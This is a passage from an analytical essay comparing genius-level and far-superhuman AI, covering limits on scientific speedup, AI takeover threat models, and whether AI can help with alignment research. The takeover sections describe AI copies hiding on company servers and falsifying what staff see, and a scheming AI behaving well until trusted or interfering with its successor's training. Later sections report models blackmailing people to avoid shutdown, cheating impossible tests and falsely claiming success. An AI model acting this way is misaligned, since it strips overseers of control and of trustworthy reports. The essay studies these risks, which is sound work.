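The model also illustrates Amodei's distinction between the short run and the long run. If AI systems needed four years to develop a laboratory technique that made experiments ten times faster, it would arrive too late to help with the first project, which would take 4.06 years at hundredfold speed. Every similar project after that would take 0.46 years at the same speed.

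Amodei's forecasts for biology follow a similar pattern. His main guess is that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which would average at least 100 years of progress per year. He doubts only that the results could start arriving so soon, because researchers must repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

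This allows a better mind to achieve more than his remark about the Machine God suggests. Over a decade, AI could achieve ten times as much as he predicts without exceeding what he considers possible.

### Doing without experiments

Critics of Amodei's argument doubt that the irreducible number is close to the number human scientists need. He partly agrees, suggesting in another footnote that AI could choose experiments more intelligently and learn more from each round. A small calculation shows how large the savings could be and what would limit them.

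Suppose a disease has a million possible explanations and exactly one is right. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 500,000 experiments on average. One who can design yes-or-no experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only 20. Even a superintelligence could not guarantee an answer in 19, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. But it might know enough biology to dismiss all but a thousand of the explanations at the outset, which would reduce the number of experiments to ten. It might also invent an instrument that gives far more information than a yes or a no.

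In this example, a sound method is enough to cut the number of experiments from 500,000 to 20, and genius-level AI would surely have one. Far-superhuman AI would only cut it further from 20 to ten. In real research, though, nobody starts with a complete list of explanations. If genius-level AI never thought of the right explanation, it could not confirm it, however many experiments it ran.

A mind that designed better drugs would also spend less time testing them, even if it was no better than anyone else at running clinical trials. According to Amodei, trials are slow in large part because they have to measure drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and it takes a very large study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that worked three times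 as well would need about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

Critics often point to the differences among humans to argue that a mind might be far more capable than a genius. All human brains weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, much of which is used for things other than abstract thought, yet some people can do intellectual work that others can't do at all. If such small physical differences matter so much, a machine with far more power and no skull to limit its size might improve a great deal before its returns declined.

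Some of Amodei's evidence supports the critics. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. If skill matters that much among professional biologists, who are already highly selected, it would be surprising if the benefits of greater skill stopped abruptly at the level of the best of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a scientist who makes one great discovery also attracts money and talented students, which help with the next. Comparisons between people also can't show directly what happens above the human range.

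The gene-editing technique CRISPR shows that the data needed for a discovery can exist for years before anyone makes it. CRISPR derives from a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Better reasoning could have saved most of that time without much new data. It's unclear whether this would have required a better mind or just more good ones, since a million diligent geniuses reading every microbiology paper might well have noticed the possibility.

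Critics also argue that AI systems could devote many times more intellectual labour to a single bottleneck than civilisation has devoted to any topic so far, so it seems rash to be sure that they would find no way round it. They might, for example, build robots that do laboratory work ten times faster than people, or molecular-scale machines that speed it up further. Robots would help most where manual work causes the delay, and hardly at all where researchers are waiting for a culture to grow.

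This is a good reason to expect more from AI than Amodei does. It is a weaker reason to expect much more from far-superhuman AI than from genius-level AI, because the country of geniuses could also supply a vast amount of labour. But if that labour removed the bottlenecks, experiments would take up less of each project, and better thinking would again make a large difference.

However, adding researchers has tended to bring diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the computer industry now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in chips. But they argue that developers could multiply artificial researchers much more easily than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial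 researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. They suggest that this could far outweigh the growing difficulty of research in every field, though they are unsure whether AI research is already slowing down. The argument applies only to the thinking, since artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

### Facts that nobody can deduce

Some critics go further and ask why a sufficiently good reasoner would need experiments at all. Our best model of the laws of physics fits on a postcard, and everything in biology follows those laws, so in principle one could calculate a drug's effect instead of testing it.

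But the laws of physics describe only how things change, so a mind also has to know what is there to begin with. Somebody who knew all of physics but had never observed the Earth wouldn't know what a dog was, let alone which proteins a dog's liver contains. Such facts are products of billions of years of evolution that could have gone differently, so a mind has to learn them by observation. Even with a full description of the starting point, simulating a whole animal particle by particle would take an impractical amount of computing. The more careful critics accept this and claim only that a far better reasoner would need far fewer observations than people do. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many fewer.

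In theory, there is a limit to how much any mind can learn from its data, but the theory doesn't show how close we are to it. Genewein and colleagues explain that the theoretical agent AIXI makes the best possible use of its data, on average, across all the environments that a computer could simulate. No mind could therefore learn from arbitrarily little data. But no computer can run AIXI, so nobody can use it to measure how much information today's scientists fail to extract from their experiments.

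DeepMind's researchers also discuss several other limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

- Physics restricts how fast information can travel, how much of it a given space can hold and how little energy a computation can use.
- The weather, living things, economies and societies change in real time, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to skip the wait.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make.
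- Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits both prediction and control.
- Some well-defined mathematical questions have no answer that any program could find, and others would take far too long to solve exactly.

The last of these limits shows how little extra computing speed may achieve by itself. If each item added to a planning problem doubles the number of combinations to search, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. To do much better, a more capable mind would have to find a method that avoids searching every combination.

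A problem that is too hard to solve exactly can often be solved well by a shortcut. Nobody will ever play provably perfect chess, because the game has too many possible positions to search, but chess programs still play superbly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that theoretical limits of this kind are true, but that we can often learn little from them about practical ability. A useful limit would have to show that a problem is hard to solve even approximately, and theorists know much less about how hard problems are to approximate. For many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be may be to find it and run it. Genewein and colleagues say the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the climate of pre-industrial times.

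Amodei is right that the world sets limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, but as his critics point out, those limits may lie far beyond anything humans have achieved.

### What AI has done in science so far

Nobody has built a far-superhuman mind, so no experiment has compared one with a country of geniuses. But researchers have begun to test whether AI can reduce the number of experiments that science needs.

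Mathematics requires almost no physical experiments, so the model above predicts that it should speed up almost as much as thinking does. Recent events fit that prediction. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a batch of several hundred mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI will add very little, but they don't show how much laboratory work a better mind could avoid, because mathematics requires almost none.

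DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold is more relevant. Amodei cites it as proof that AI can solve important biological problems much more effectively than people, who had spent decades on careful physical models. Biologists can now often look up a protein's predicted shape instead of working it out in the laboratory. However, the program learned from a large collection of shapes that scientists had already determined by experiment. It is also a specialised tool, so its success doesn't show what greater general intelligence would do.

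*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tests this more directly, using a system that chooses its own experiments. A language model proposes several competing hypotheses, and the system picks the experiment that should best tell them apart, then revises the hypotheses based on the result. On three sets of simulated problems, it recovered the underlying mechanisms more accurately than earlier methods and with fewer experiments. This is the halving strategy from the example of the million explanations, except that the AI has to produce the explanations itself. The reduction in experiments might be smaller in a real laboratory, where samples get contaminated and equipment breaks down. The gain also came partly from a better procedure for selecting experiments, which any competent researcher could adopt, and it depended on the quality of the language model's hypotheses.

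Language models have done worse without such a procedure. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested whether they could choose each new experiment just by reading the results of earlier ones. The researchers replaced the real results with random ones, which should badly mislead any model that was learning from them. They concluded that neither the open-source nor the proprietary models they tested used the results to choose what to try next. The models seemed to rely on what they already knew about the subject. Combining that knowledge with a conventional search method looked more promising. These models are now more than a year old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

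There is little other evidence about this skill. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for it, notes that research on automating science has largely overlooked experimental design as a separate stage. Yet measuring this skill would do the most to settle the argument. Developers could track how many real experiments successive models need to solve the same kind of problem. If the number kept falling as models improved, with no sign of levelling off near what the best human scientists need, Amodei's view of the Machine God would look doubtful. If it levelled off early, his critics would have to explain why still better models should need fewer experiments.

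How much more such minds could achieve probably differs between fields. A far-superhuman mind might be enormously better than 100 million geniuses at inventing mathematical concepts, somewhat better at finding drugs and hardly better at forecasting the weather a month ahead. So even if Amodei is right about medicine, planners can't treat a far-superhuman mind and a large number of geniuses as equivalent in every field.

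### Limits that depend on the AI's aims

Part of Amodei's argument assumes the AI is aligned. He lists human constraints among his five factors because an aligned AI would not want to break laws, harm people or disrupt society to get results sooner. He also thinks the pace he predicts is close to the fastest society can absorb without extreme turbulence. To that extent, he is forecasting how fast an aligned AI would choose to go, and a more intelligent AI with the same aims might go no faster.

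He acknowledged to Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars, build automated factories and set up its own society. He added that his company isn't trying to solve this problem, because it wants AI that improves human society, and people can accept only so much change at a time. A misaligned AI could ignore the laws and habits that slow down a new medicine, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish and build its factories from physical materials.

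## Does the risk of an AI takeover depend on the level of AI assumed?

The chance of an AI takeover depends on which level of AI developers reach, whether AI at that level could take over, and whether it would try. Two people who disagree about only one of these, such as the level, can give very different estimates of the risk. Slow experiments would hold back an AI that wanted to cure ageing, but they might hardly hinder one that wanted power, because it could do much of the work with computers, money and weapons that already exist.

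### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they would succeed. He leaves the question of why they would try for later.

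Karnofsky's answer rests on an estimate of how many copies of the AI there would be. Using figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The operations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. He says "several hundred million", which he calculates is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

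The number of copies is the compute used for training divided by the compute needed to run each copy, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure without changing the training compute would leave about 32 million copies, though he notes that using all her central assumptions would give more copies than his own figure. A million copies in Amodei's country would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, so the two pictures are fairly close. Both describe AI at or slightly below genius level whose strength comes from numbers.

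Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Because people could respond by switching off the servers, Karnofsky thinks the copies would first need a headquarters where they could run safely. They might use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent buildings and servers for them. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and falsify what its staff saw, so that the copies appeared to be working hard for it. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well. He compares them to supporters of a revolution, who avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to win together.

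Running only a few copies would not remove the danger. Karnofsky borrows the phrase "dry tinder everywhere" from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe a world with plenty of computing power and few AI systems using it. One AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself and earn money to rent more.

He calls these steps speculative and relies more on a comparison. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, we would have good reason to worry. The comparison is persuasive about skill and numbers, but it assumes that the attackers all cooperate. Hundreds of millions of humans have never done that, though copies of one model might cooperate more easily.

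### Winning by better plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind better than humans at nearly every kind of prediction and steering. Wars and political struggles are largely contests of prediction and steering, so such a mind would normally win them, even without a large population of AIs. Their definition therefore almost includes the ability to take over.

According to the summary in Cold Takes, Bostrom had earlier described how a mind of this kind might improve its own design, hack into computers around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly and invent weapons that are cheap and fast to build. It might also plan well enough to avoid attempting anything that people could detect and stop.

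This last ability is the main practical difference between the two arguments. Hundreds of millions of copies use a lot of electricity and chips and have to communicate with one another, which gives people several ways to notice them. A much better planner might need only a few copies and could avoid whatever people were watching for. Counting chips is therefore a better defence against a takeover by many copies than against one by a better planner.

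However, the second argument depends on how much better than human plans a plan can be. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the usual argument that AI is an existential risk, that some tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. She suggests that planning might also leave little room, if plans more than slightly more complicated than today's would fail because the world is too uncertain. But she expects plenty of room in competitive tasks, because a competitor gains from every improvement that puts it ahead of its opponent. A struggle for control of the world is a competitive task, so returns to intelligence could stay high there even if they fell in medicine.

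### Objections to the claim that AI could take over

Amodei writes in his January essay that the country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, whether by force or through influence. Its citizens could divide their work among cyber operations, new technology, building relationships and statecraft. He reasons that people once feared Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, so they should expect that a much more capable country might too. He gives no probability. He is more hopeful than MIRI, but clearly not because he pictures an AI too weak to win.

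Amodei thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He adds that they might not need to, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. This is a good answer for an AI that rules through people. An AI that tried to do without people would need robots to run its power stations and replace its chips, and building those robots would take time. Until then, its lack of a body would be a weakness, provided people knew they were in a fight.

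Other AI systems might also stop a rogue one, but Amodei fears they could all become misaligned together. He adds that some technologies favour the attacker, so a few misaligned copies could do enormous damage even if most were aligned. A biological weapon, for instance, may be much easier to release than to defend against.

Karnofsky has given this objection more weight over time. In 2022 he thought a balance of power would not help if AI systems shared goals that differed from ours and were willing to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI relative to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the need for AI systems at different companies to coordinate. He still thought people would be in great trouble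 if nearly all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if they were far more capable than humans. But he said that if several responsible companies had trustworthy AI, their systems could detect and resist the others, and that the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won.

Grace's main objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to what their society has built up. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. She adds that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not have cut that work to an afternoon.

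This objection is strong against the idea that one slightly superhuman machine could conquer the world, but much weaker against a country of geniuses, which has the population of a society and can read most of what humanity has written down. Grace herself says that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She expects a takeover to fail if the AI systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, and to succeed if they were as capable as a million of today's civilisations. Amodei's country falls between these two cases, so they don't settle how likely it would be to succeed.

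She also points out that power depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust, which AI systems may lack. Intelligence seems to make up only partly for lacking them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. An AI whose owners keep its wages may do brilliant work for years without gaining any power of its own.

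One possible answer is that AIs could obtain money and property through human allies or theft, as the AI copies do in Karnofsky's scenario. Companies also have commercial reasons to give AIs much of what Grace lists.

Grace also notes that much of the standard argument would apply to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet nobody expects one to exterminate humanity. One explanation is that a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or tell the police. A company staffed by copies of one misaligned model would lack that safeguard.

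It is therefore hard to assign a capability level a single chance of a successful takeover, because what an AI can do depends on who opposes it. Grace observes that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using AI tools in late 2022. Similarly, a far-superhuman mind that appeared this year would face hardly any AI that could match it. If it appeared after a decade of work by trustworthy genius-level systems, it would face much better defences, although these might still not be enough.

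*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places the level at which AI can deceive the people and AI systems that check it "likely between AGI and ASI". The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. A sudden improvement would be more dangerous because the systems that people had already checked and trusted would be much weaker than the newest ones, and there would be little time to strengthen defences.

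### Would it choose to?

Amodei thinks this is the key question. He rejects the view that an AI trained to obey would never do anything dangerous unprompted. AI models have already shown obsessions, deception, blackmail and other behaviour that nobody asked for, unlike robot vacuum cleaners, which people don't worry will turn murderous.

He also rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. As he describes the usual argument, developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and more power helps with almost all of them. The model therefore learns either to seek power for its own sake or to work out in each new task that power would help. It then treats the real world as another task and takes control of it.

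According to Amodei, this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. One of its hidden assumptions is that an AI pursues one narrow, consistent goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complicated than that. A model learns many humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas, from human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and it can teach the model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned to work as a conscientious employee would not have to work out its methods from its goals alone.

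Grace describes a similar possibility more abstractly, distinguishing a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best achieves its aims, from a "pseudo-agent", which works towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. Her example is an AI that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and plan strategy but not invent machines to control shoppers' brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour it learned. Businesses might prefer such an AI, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

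Amodei does accept a more moderate version of the pessimists' argument. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, the destructive ones could threaten first individuals and eventually everyone. This can happen without any general drive for power. A model might:

- imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read
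- decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals
- conclude that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating the other players
- develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person.

It might also simply have a power-hungry character, like a villain who enjoys plotting more than whatever the plot is for.

Some of Amodei's evidence comes from experiments on Anthropic's own model. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' leading models often did the same. Critics object that the researchers set a trap for the model and shouldn't be surprised that it fell in. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar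 traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards. His reply is fair but supports only the moderate version. The experiments show that a model can turn hostile in some circumstances, but they can't show how often those circumstances will arise or whether the hostility would last long enough to carry out a takeover.

He concludes that misalignment is neither inevitable nor "even probable, from first principles", though it is a real risk. He doesn't say how large.

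### The pessimists' reply

In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira and Harlan Stewart discussed Amodei's essay on Shapira's podcast. Stewart works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself. He complained that Amodei kept refuting the claim that disaster is inevitable, which Stewart and his colleagues don't make. He thinks the real question is whether the risk is high enough to justify a pause. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 per cent, and the chance of disaster from a superintelligence built tomorrow with current methods at probably over 90 per cent. Most of his optimism, he said, comes from the hope that nobody will build one that way.

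Stewart is right to object to the word "inevitable", since MIRI is campaigning for a ban, which would make no sense if the outcome could not be prevented. But replacing "inevitable" with "over 90 per cent" would not settle the disagreement, because Amodei also denies that theory alone can show that misalignment is probable. Stewart also finds it odd to fault an argument for not being a proof. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any forecast about one, including Amodei's, relies on some theory to connect it with today's models.

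Stewart and Shapira also defend the theory itself, arguing that an AI able to make scientific breakthroughs or outwit generals must be good at choosing actions for their results. Stewart points out that a general who has won battles would obviously beat an actor who has convincingly played generals in films if the two fought a war. Shapira compares a model's personality to a driver and its ability to find effective plans to an engine, which companies keep making more powerful. Even if Claude turned out to be an excellent driver, somebody could change a little code to put a worse driver in the same car, or ask Claude to write a new AI with its abilities but not its character.

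This argument shows that a capable AI would know how to take over, but not that it would want to. Changing the AI's character is a serious danger, but if a person does it deliberately, that is misuse, which Amodei treats as a separate risk. The argument bears more directly on a takeover if the AI changes itself or carelessly builds a successor, and its good character is lost in the process.

Stewart adds that it makes no difference whether an AI has one goal or several, since someone who wants three things can describe the combination as a single goal. That is true, but the LessWrong post draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. A combined goal can include dealing honourably with people, and an AI could pursue such a goal very effectively without harming anyone. The content of an AI's goals therefore matters more than how many it has or how consistently it pursues them. Nobody can yet reliably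 identify those goals by examining a model's internals.

An AI's willingness to attempt a takeover also depends on its ability to succeed. Grace remarks that she would like some good romance and that controlling the universe might help, but that it is far too difficult to be worth attempting. The same is true of most human goals. If a takeover became easy and safe for an AI, it might be worthwhile for many more goals. An AI with the same goals could therefore leave people alone at genius level but move against them at a higher level.

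In a 2025 interview, Karnofsky said the ideal strategy for a scheming AI would be to do nothing wrong, be as helpful as possible, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Good behaviour at genius level is therefore limited evidence about what stronger AI would do. But the company may soon replace the model with another that has different goals, and a model that expected this might instead interfere with its successor's training. A clumsy early attempt could help people by warning them while they could still respond.

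### How the assumed level changes the total

The answers to the three questions can be combined into a total risk of takeover. The risk from each level of AI is the chance of reaching that level, times the chance that AI at that level could take over, times the chance that it would try if it could. The total is the sum of these risks. "Level" here means the most capable AI that exists by some date, such as 2040, or at the moment of a takeover if that comes first, so that no future is counted twice.

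Suppose two people agree on how dangerous each level is. This table uses only invented numbers and, for simplicity, assumes that AI reaches one of the two levels.

| | Genius-level AI | Far-superhuman AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it could take over | 40% | 80% | |
| Chance that it would try if it could | 5% | 50% | |
| Chance of takeover at this level | 2% | 40% | |
| First person's chance of reaching this level | 90% | 10% | 5.8% |
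| Second person's chance of reaching this level | 10% | 90% | 36.2% |

The first person's total risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, and the second's is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2%. The second estimate is more than six times the first, although the two people agree on the risk from each kind of AI. Even for the first person, most of the risk comes from far-superhuman AI, which contributes 4 of the 5.8 percentage points despite being unlikely.

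Whether the two people really disagree depends on what the percentages in the last two rows mean. If the first person believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will build far-superhuman AI by 2040, that is a forecast, and the second person disputes it. Evidence such as how quickly AI systems improve once they do most of the research could show which of them is closer.

But suppose the first person has merely decided to write about genius-level AI, perhaps because it is easier to plan for. The weights are then only a choice of subject, not a forecast, and the 5.8 per cent isn't an estimate of the total risk. It can't be compared with the second person's 36.2 per cent, because the two figures are answers to different questions. Asking the first person how likely far-superhuman AI is would show whether this is the case. If the answer is 90 per cent, the apparent disagreement disappears.

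Amodei's essay is hard to classify on this question. He chose to discuss genius-level AI, which he calls powerful AI, and he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. But he also expected people to use such AI to build something more powerful, and it is unclear whether the good odds cover that too.

Stewart is more explicit. He gives one figure for the overall risk and another for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence with current methods. Suppose the second figure is 95 per cent and there is no risk otherwise. His overall range of 60 to 90 per cent then implies a chance of about 63 to 95 per cent that somebody builds it that way. He and a colleague could agree that such a system would be deadly and still differ widely on the overall risk, because one had more faith in governments to prevent it from being built.

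The chance of reaching a level also depends partly on what people decide to do. A ban like MIRI's is meant to make far-superhuman AI less likely to be built, while Amodei's training and interpretability research are meant to make AI less likely to try to take over. If a ban halved the second person's 90 per cent, so that AI stopped at genius level instead, the total risk would fall from 36.2 to 19.1 per cent. Halving the chance that AI would try to take over, at both levels, would reduce it to 18.1 per cent. For the first person, the ban would reduce the risk from 5.8 to 3.9 per cent, and the research would reduce it to 2.9 per cent. Although the two people agree on how dangerous each level is, the first has a clearer reason to prefer the research, while the second has nearly as much reason to favour the ban.

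The weights can explain only some of the difference between estimates. However these two people weighted the levels, both totals would stay between 2 and 40 per cent. Stewart's figure of over 90 per cent assumes a superintelligence, so anyone who puts the risk from the same machine, built with the same methods, at 40 per cent disagrees with him about how dangerous that machine would be.

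## Is genius-level AI easier to control, and would that stage last long enough to help?

Many transition plans, including OpenAI's Superalignment and *The Checklist*, rely on AI at about genius level to help solve alignment for whatever comes after it. For these plans to work, people must be able to control genius-level AI, the AI must be able to do the research, and AI must stay near that level until the research is finished. These conditions partly conflict, because a more capable AI would be better at alignment research but also harder to control and better at building its own successor.

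### Checking the work of a near-peer

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A mathematician who would never have thought of a proof can often confirm that each step follows, if the steps use ideas she knows or can learn. AI slightly better than the best human experts would probably use such ideas most of the time. If no single reviewer could follow an argument, a group of specialists might be able to follow it together, and they could repeat the key experiments.

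A far-superhuman AI might justify its proposals with concepts that no human has. Reviewers could then judge a proposal only by its results, and a flawed method for aligning the next AI might result in a takeover. A far-superhuman AI could also hide a deliberate flaw more easily, because it would know what reviewers were likely to miss. A genius-level AI would find this harder because its reviewers would be about as clever as it is.

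Nobody can test this comparison directly, since no far-superhuman AI exists. As a partial substitute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing tasks that experts can check but amateurs can't, then measuring how much different methods help the amateurs, with the experts' verdicts as the right answers. Success would be more reassuring about near-peers than about far-superhuman AI, because far-superhuman AI might exceed experts by much more than experts exceed amateurs.

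Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect research done by AIs to be hard to check long before it becomes incomprehensible. They set aside the possibility that the AIs are scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even without scheming, they argue, the AIs could make mistakes that nobody notices, and a company that relied on their work could deploy a misaligned successor while believing it was safe.

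The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but alignment research includes many on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For instance, researchers have to decide what a model's honesty in a test implies about its behaviour when it has a real chance to seize power.

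Whole fields have made errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The delay did little harm in physics, but in alignment people might discover the error only after deploying the AI.

AIs doing research may also make errors that are harder to spot than human ones. Developers train them partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that people miss. Other errors may be unlike anything a human would do. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer would understand this mistake immediately if someone pointed it out, but might not think to look for it.

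As evidence from current models, Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could easily recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Someone who asks an AI to solve alignment won't know whether the task is possible, so similar failures would be harder to recognise.

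### Too much work to review

Even if reviewers could understand each piece of research, they might not have time to read it all. Suppose 1 per cent of a million copies in Amodei's country worked on alignment at ten times human speed. These 10,000 copies would do the work of 100,000 human researchers. If a human researcher writes two papers a year, the copies would write 200,000. A reviewer who spent a week on each paper could read about 50 a year, so reading them all would take 4,000 full-time expert reviewers. If the copies worked at 100 times human speed, it would take 40,000.

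With only 1,000 reviewers, people would read a quarter of the papers. If one paper in 1,000 contained a fatal error, they would never see 150 of the 200 bad ones. They could instead limit the copies to 50,000 papers a year and read everything. That would still be 25 times as many as the reviewers could have written themselves, so human review would slow the research without making it pointless. The calculation assumes that a reviewer can find a paper's errors in a week, which is doubtful for fuzzy tasks.

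Someone who read every paper would still have to work out how much confidence the papers justify together. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if there were a 5 per cent chance that all ten relied on the same false assumption, that chance would be at least 5 per cent. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, because the copies have the same training.

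If people asked an AI to pick out the most important papers, they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose having an AI periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much information they preserved. People would have less to read, though an error in the original research could survive in the shorter version.

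AI systems can cause trouble through their number and speed even when they are well below genius level. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fell short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Genius-level AI would be easier to control than far-superhuman AI, but people might not be able to control far-superhuman AI at all, so this doesn't mean that genius-level AI would be easy to control.

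### Could AI solve alignment without being able to take over?

Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb*, doubts that a useful and safe level of capability exists. He challenges a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines AI that outperforms the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, but isn't much more capable than that requires. Greenblatt also supposes that the AI is aligned well enough to try hard on open-ended tasks that people can't easily check.

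Rogero replies that such skills, combined with the speed and number of current models, might already be enough to take over the world. He also expects the AI to understand its own motives well enough to discover any misalignment, for two reasons. Human instructions contain conflicts and gaps, so an AI that follows them sensibly must be good at reconciling competing aims. It would also spend years of subjective time studying the motives of AI systems.

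He thinks weaker AI would not help either, and quotes a colleague's list of what people would get if they asked slightly superhuman AI to do alignment work:

- AI that admits it is stumped too
- AI that knows helping is against its interests, and refuses, sabotages the work or tries to escape
- AI that is confidently wrong and leads people to disaster
- AI that visibly makes no progress.

The list leaves out AI that wants to help and succeeds, the case Greenblatt was describing. Rogero excludes it because he believes developers can train AI for competence but not for goodness. He adds that if they could already build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment.

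Rogero gives about a 60 per cent chance that a misaligned AI with the skills in the thought experiment would mean defeat for humanity. He is over 90 per cent confident that an AI able to solve alignment would be able to wonder why it should. He gives a 2 per cent chance that companies will find and maintain a level at which AI can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. The last two figures are mainly about what the AI would understand, while the first is about its power and leaves a substantial chance that people would survive a rebellion by AI of this kind. As one commenter on the post points out, some people who hope to use misaligned AI for research expect it to know that it is misaligned and think they can get useful work from it anyway.

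In the comments, Greenblatt conceded that AI at this level would be a serious threat and hard to control while doing useful work. He thought it could probably take over without becoming any more capable if people deployed it widely without strong countermeasures and let industry expand for several years. He claimed only that people might get a good deal of help from AI too weak to rebel, not that such AI could fully automate safety research.

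He disagreed, however, about whether the AI would want to rebel. He thought it reasonably likely that AI of this kind would not scheme, even after it understood its own motives better and without any major advance in alignment, and that a dedicated effort could make this more likely. He accepted that it would be very hard for people to align wildly superhuman AI directly, but thought it might be much easier to align AI only just capable enough to take over the research.

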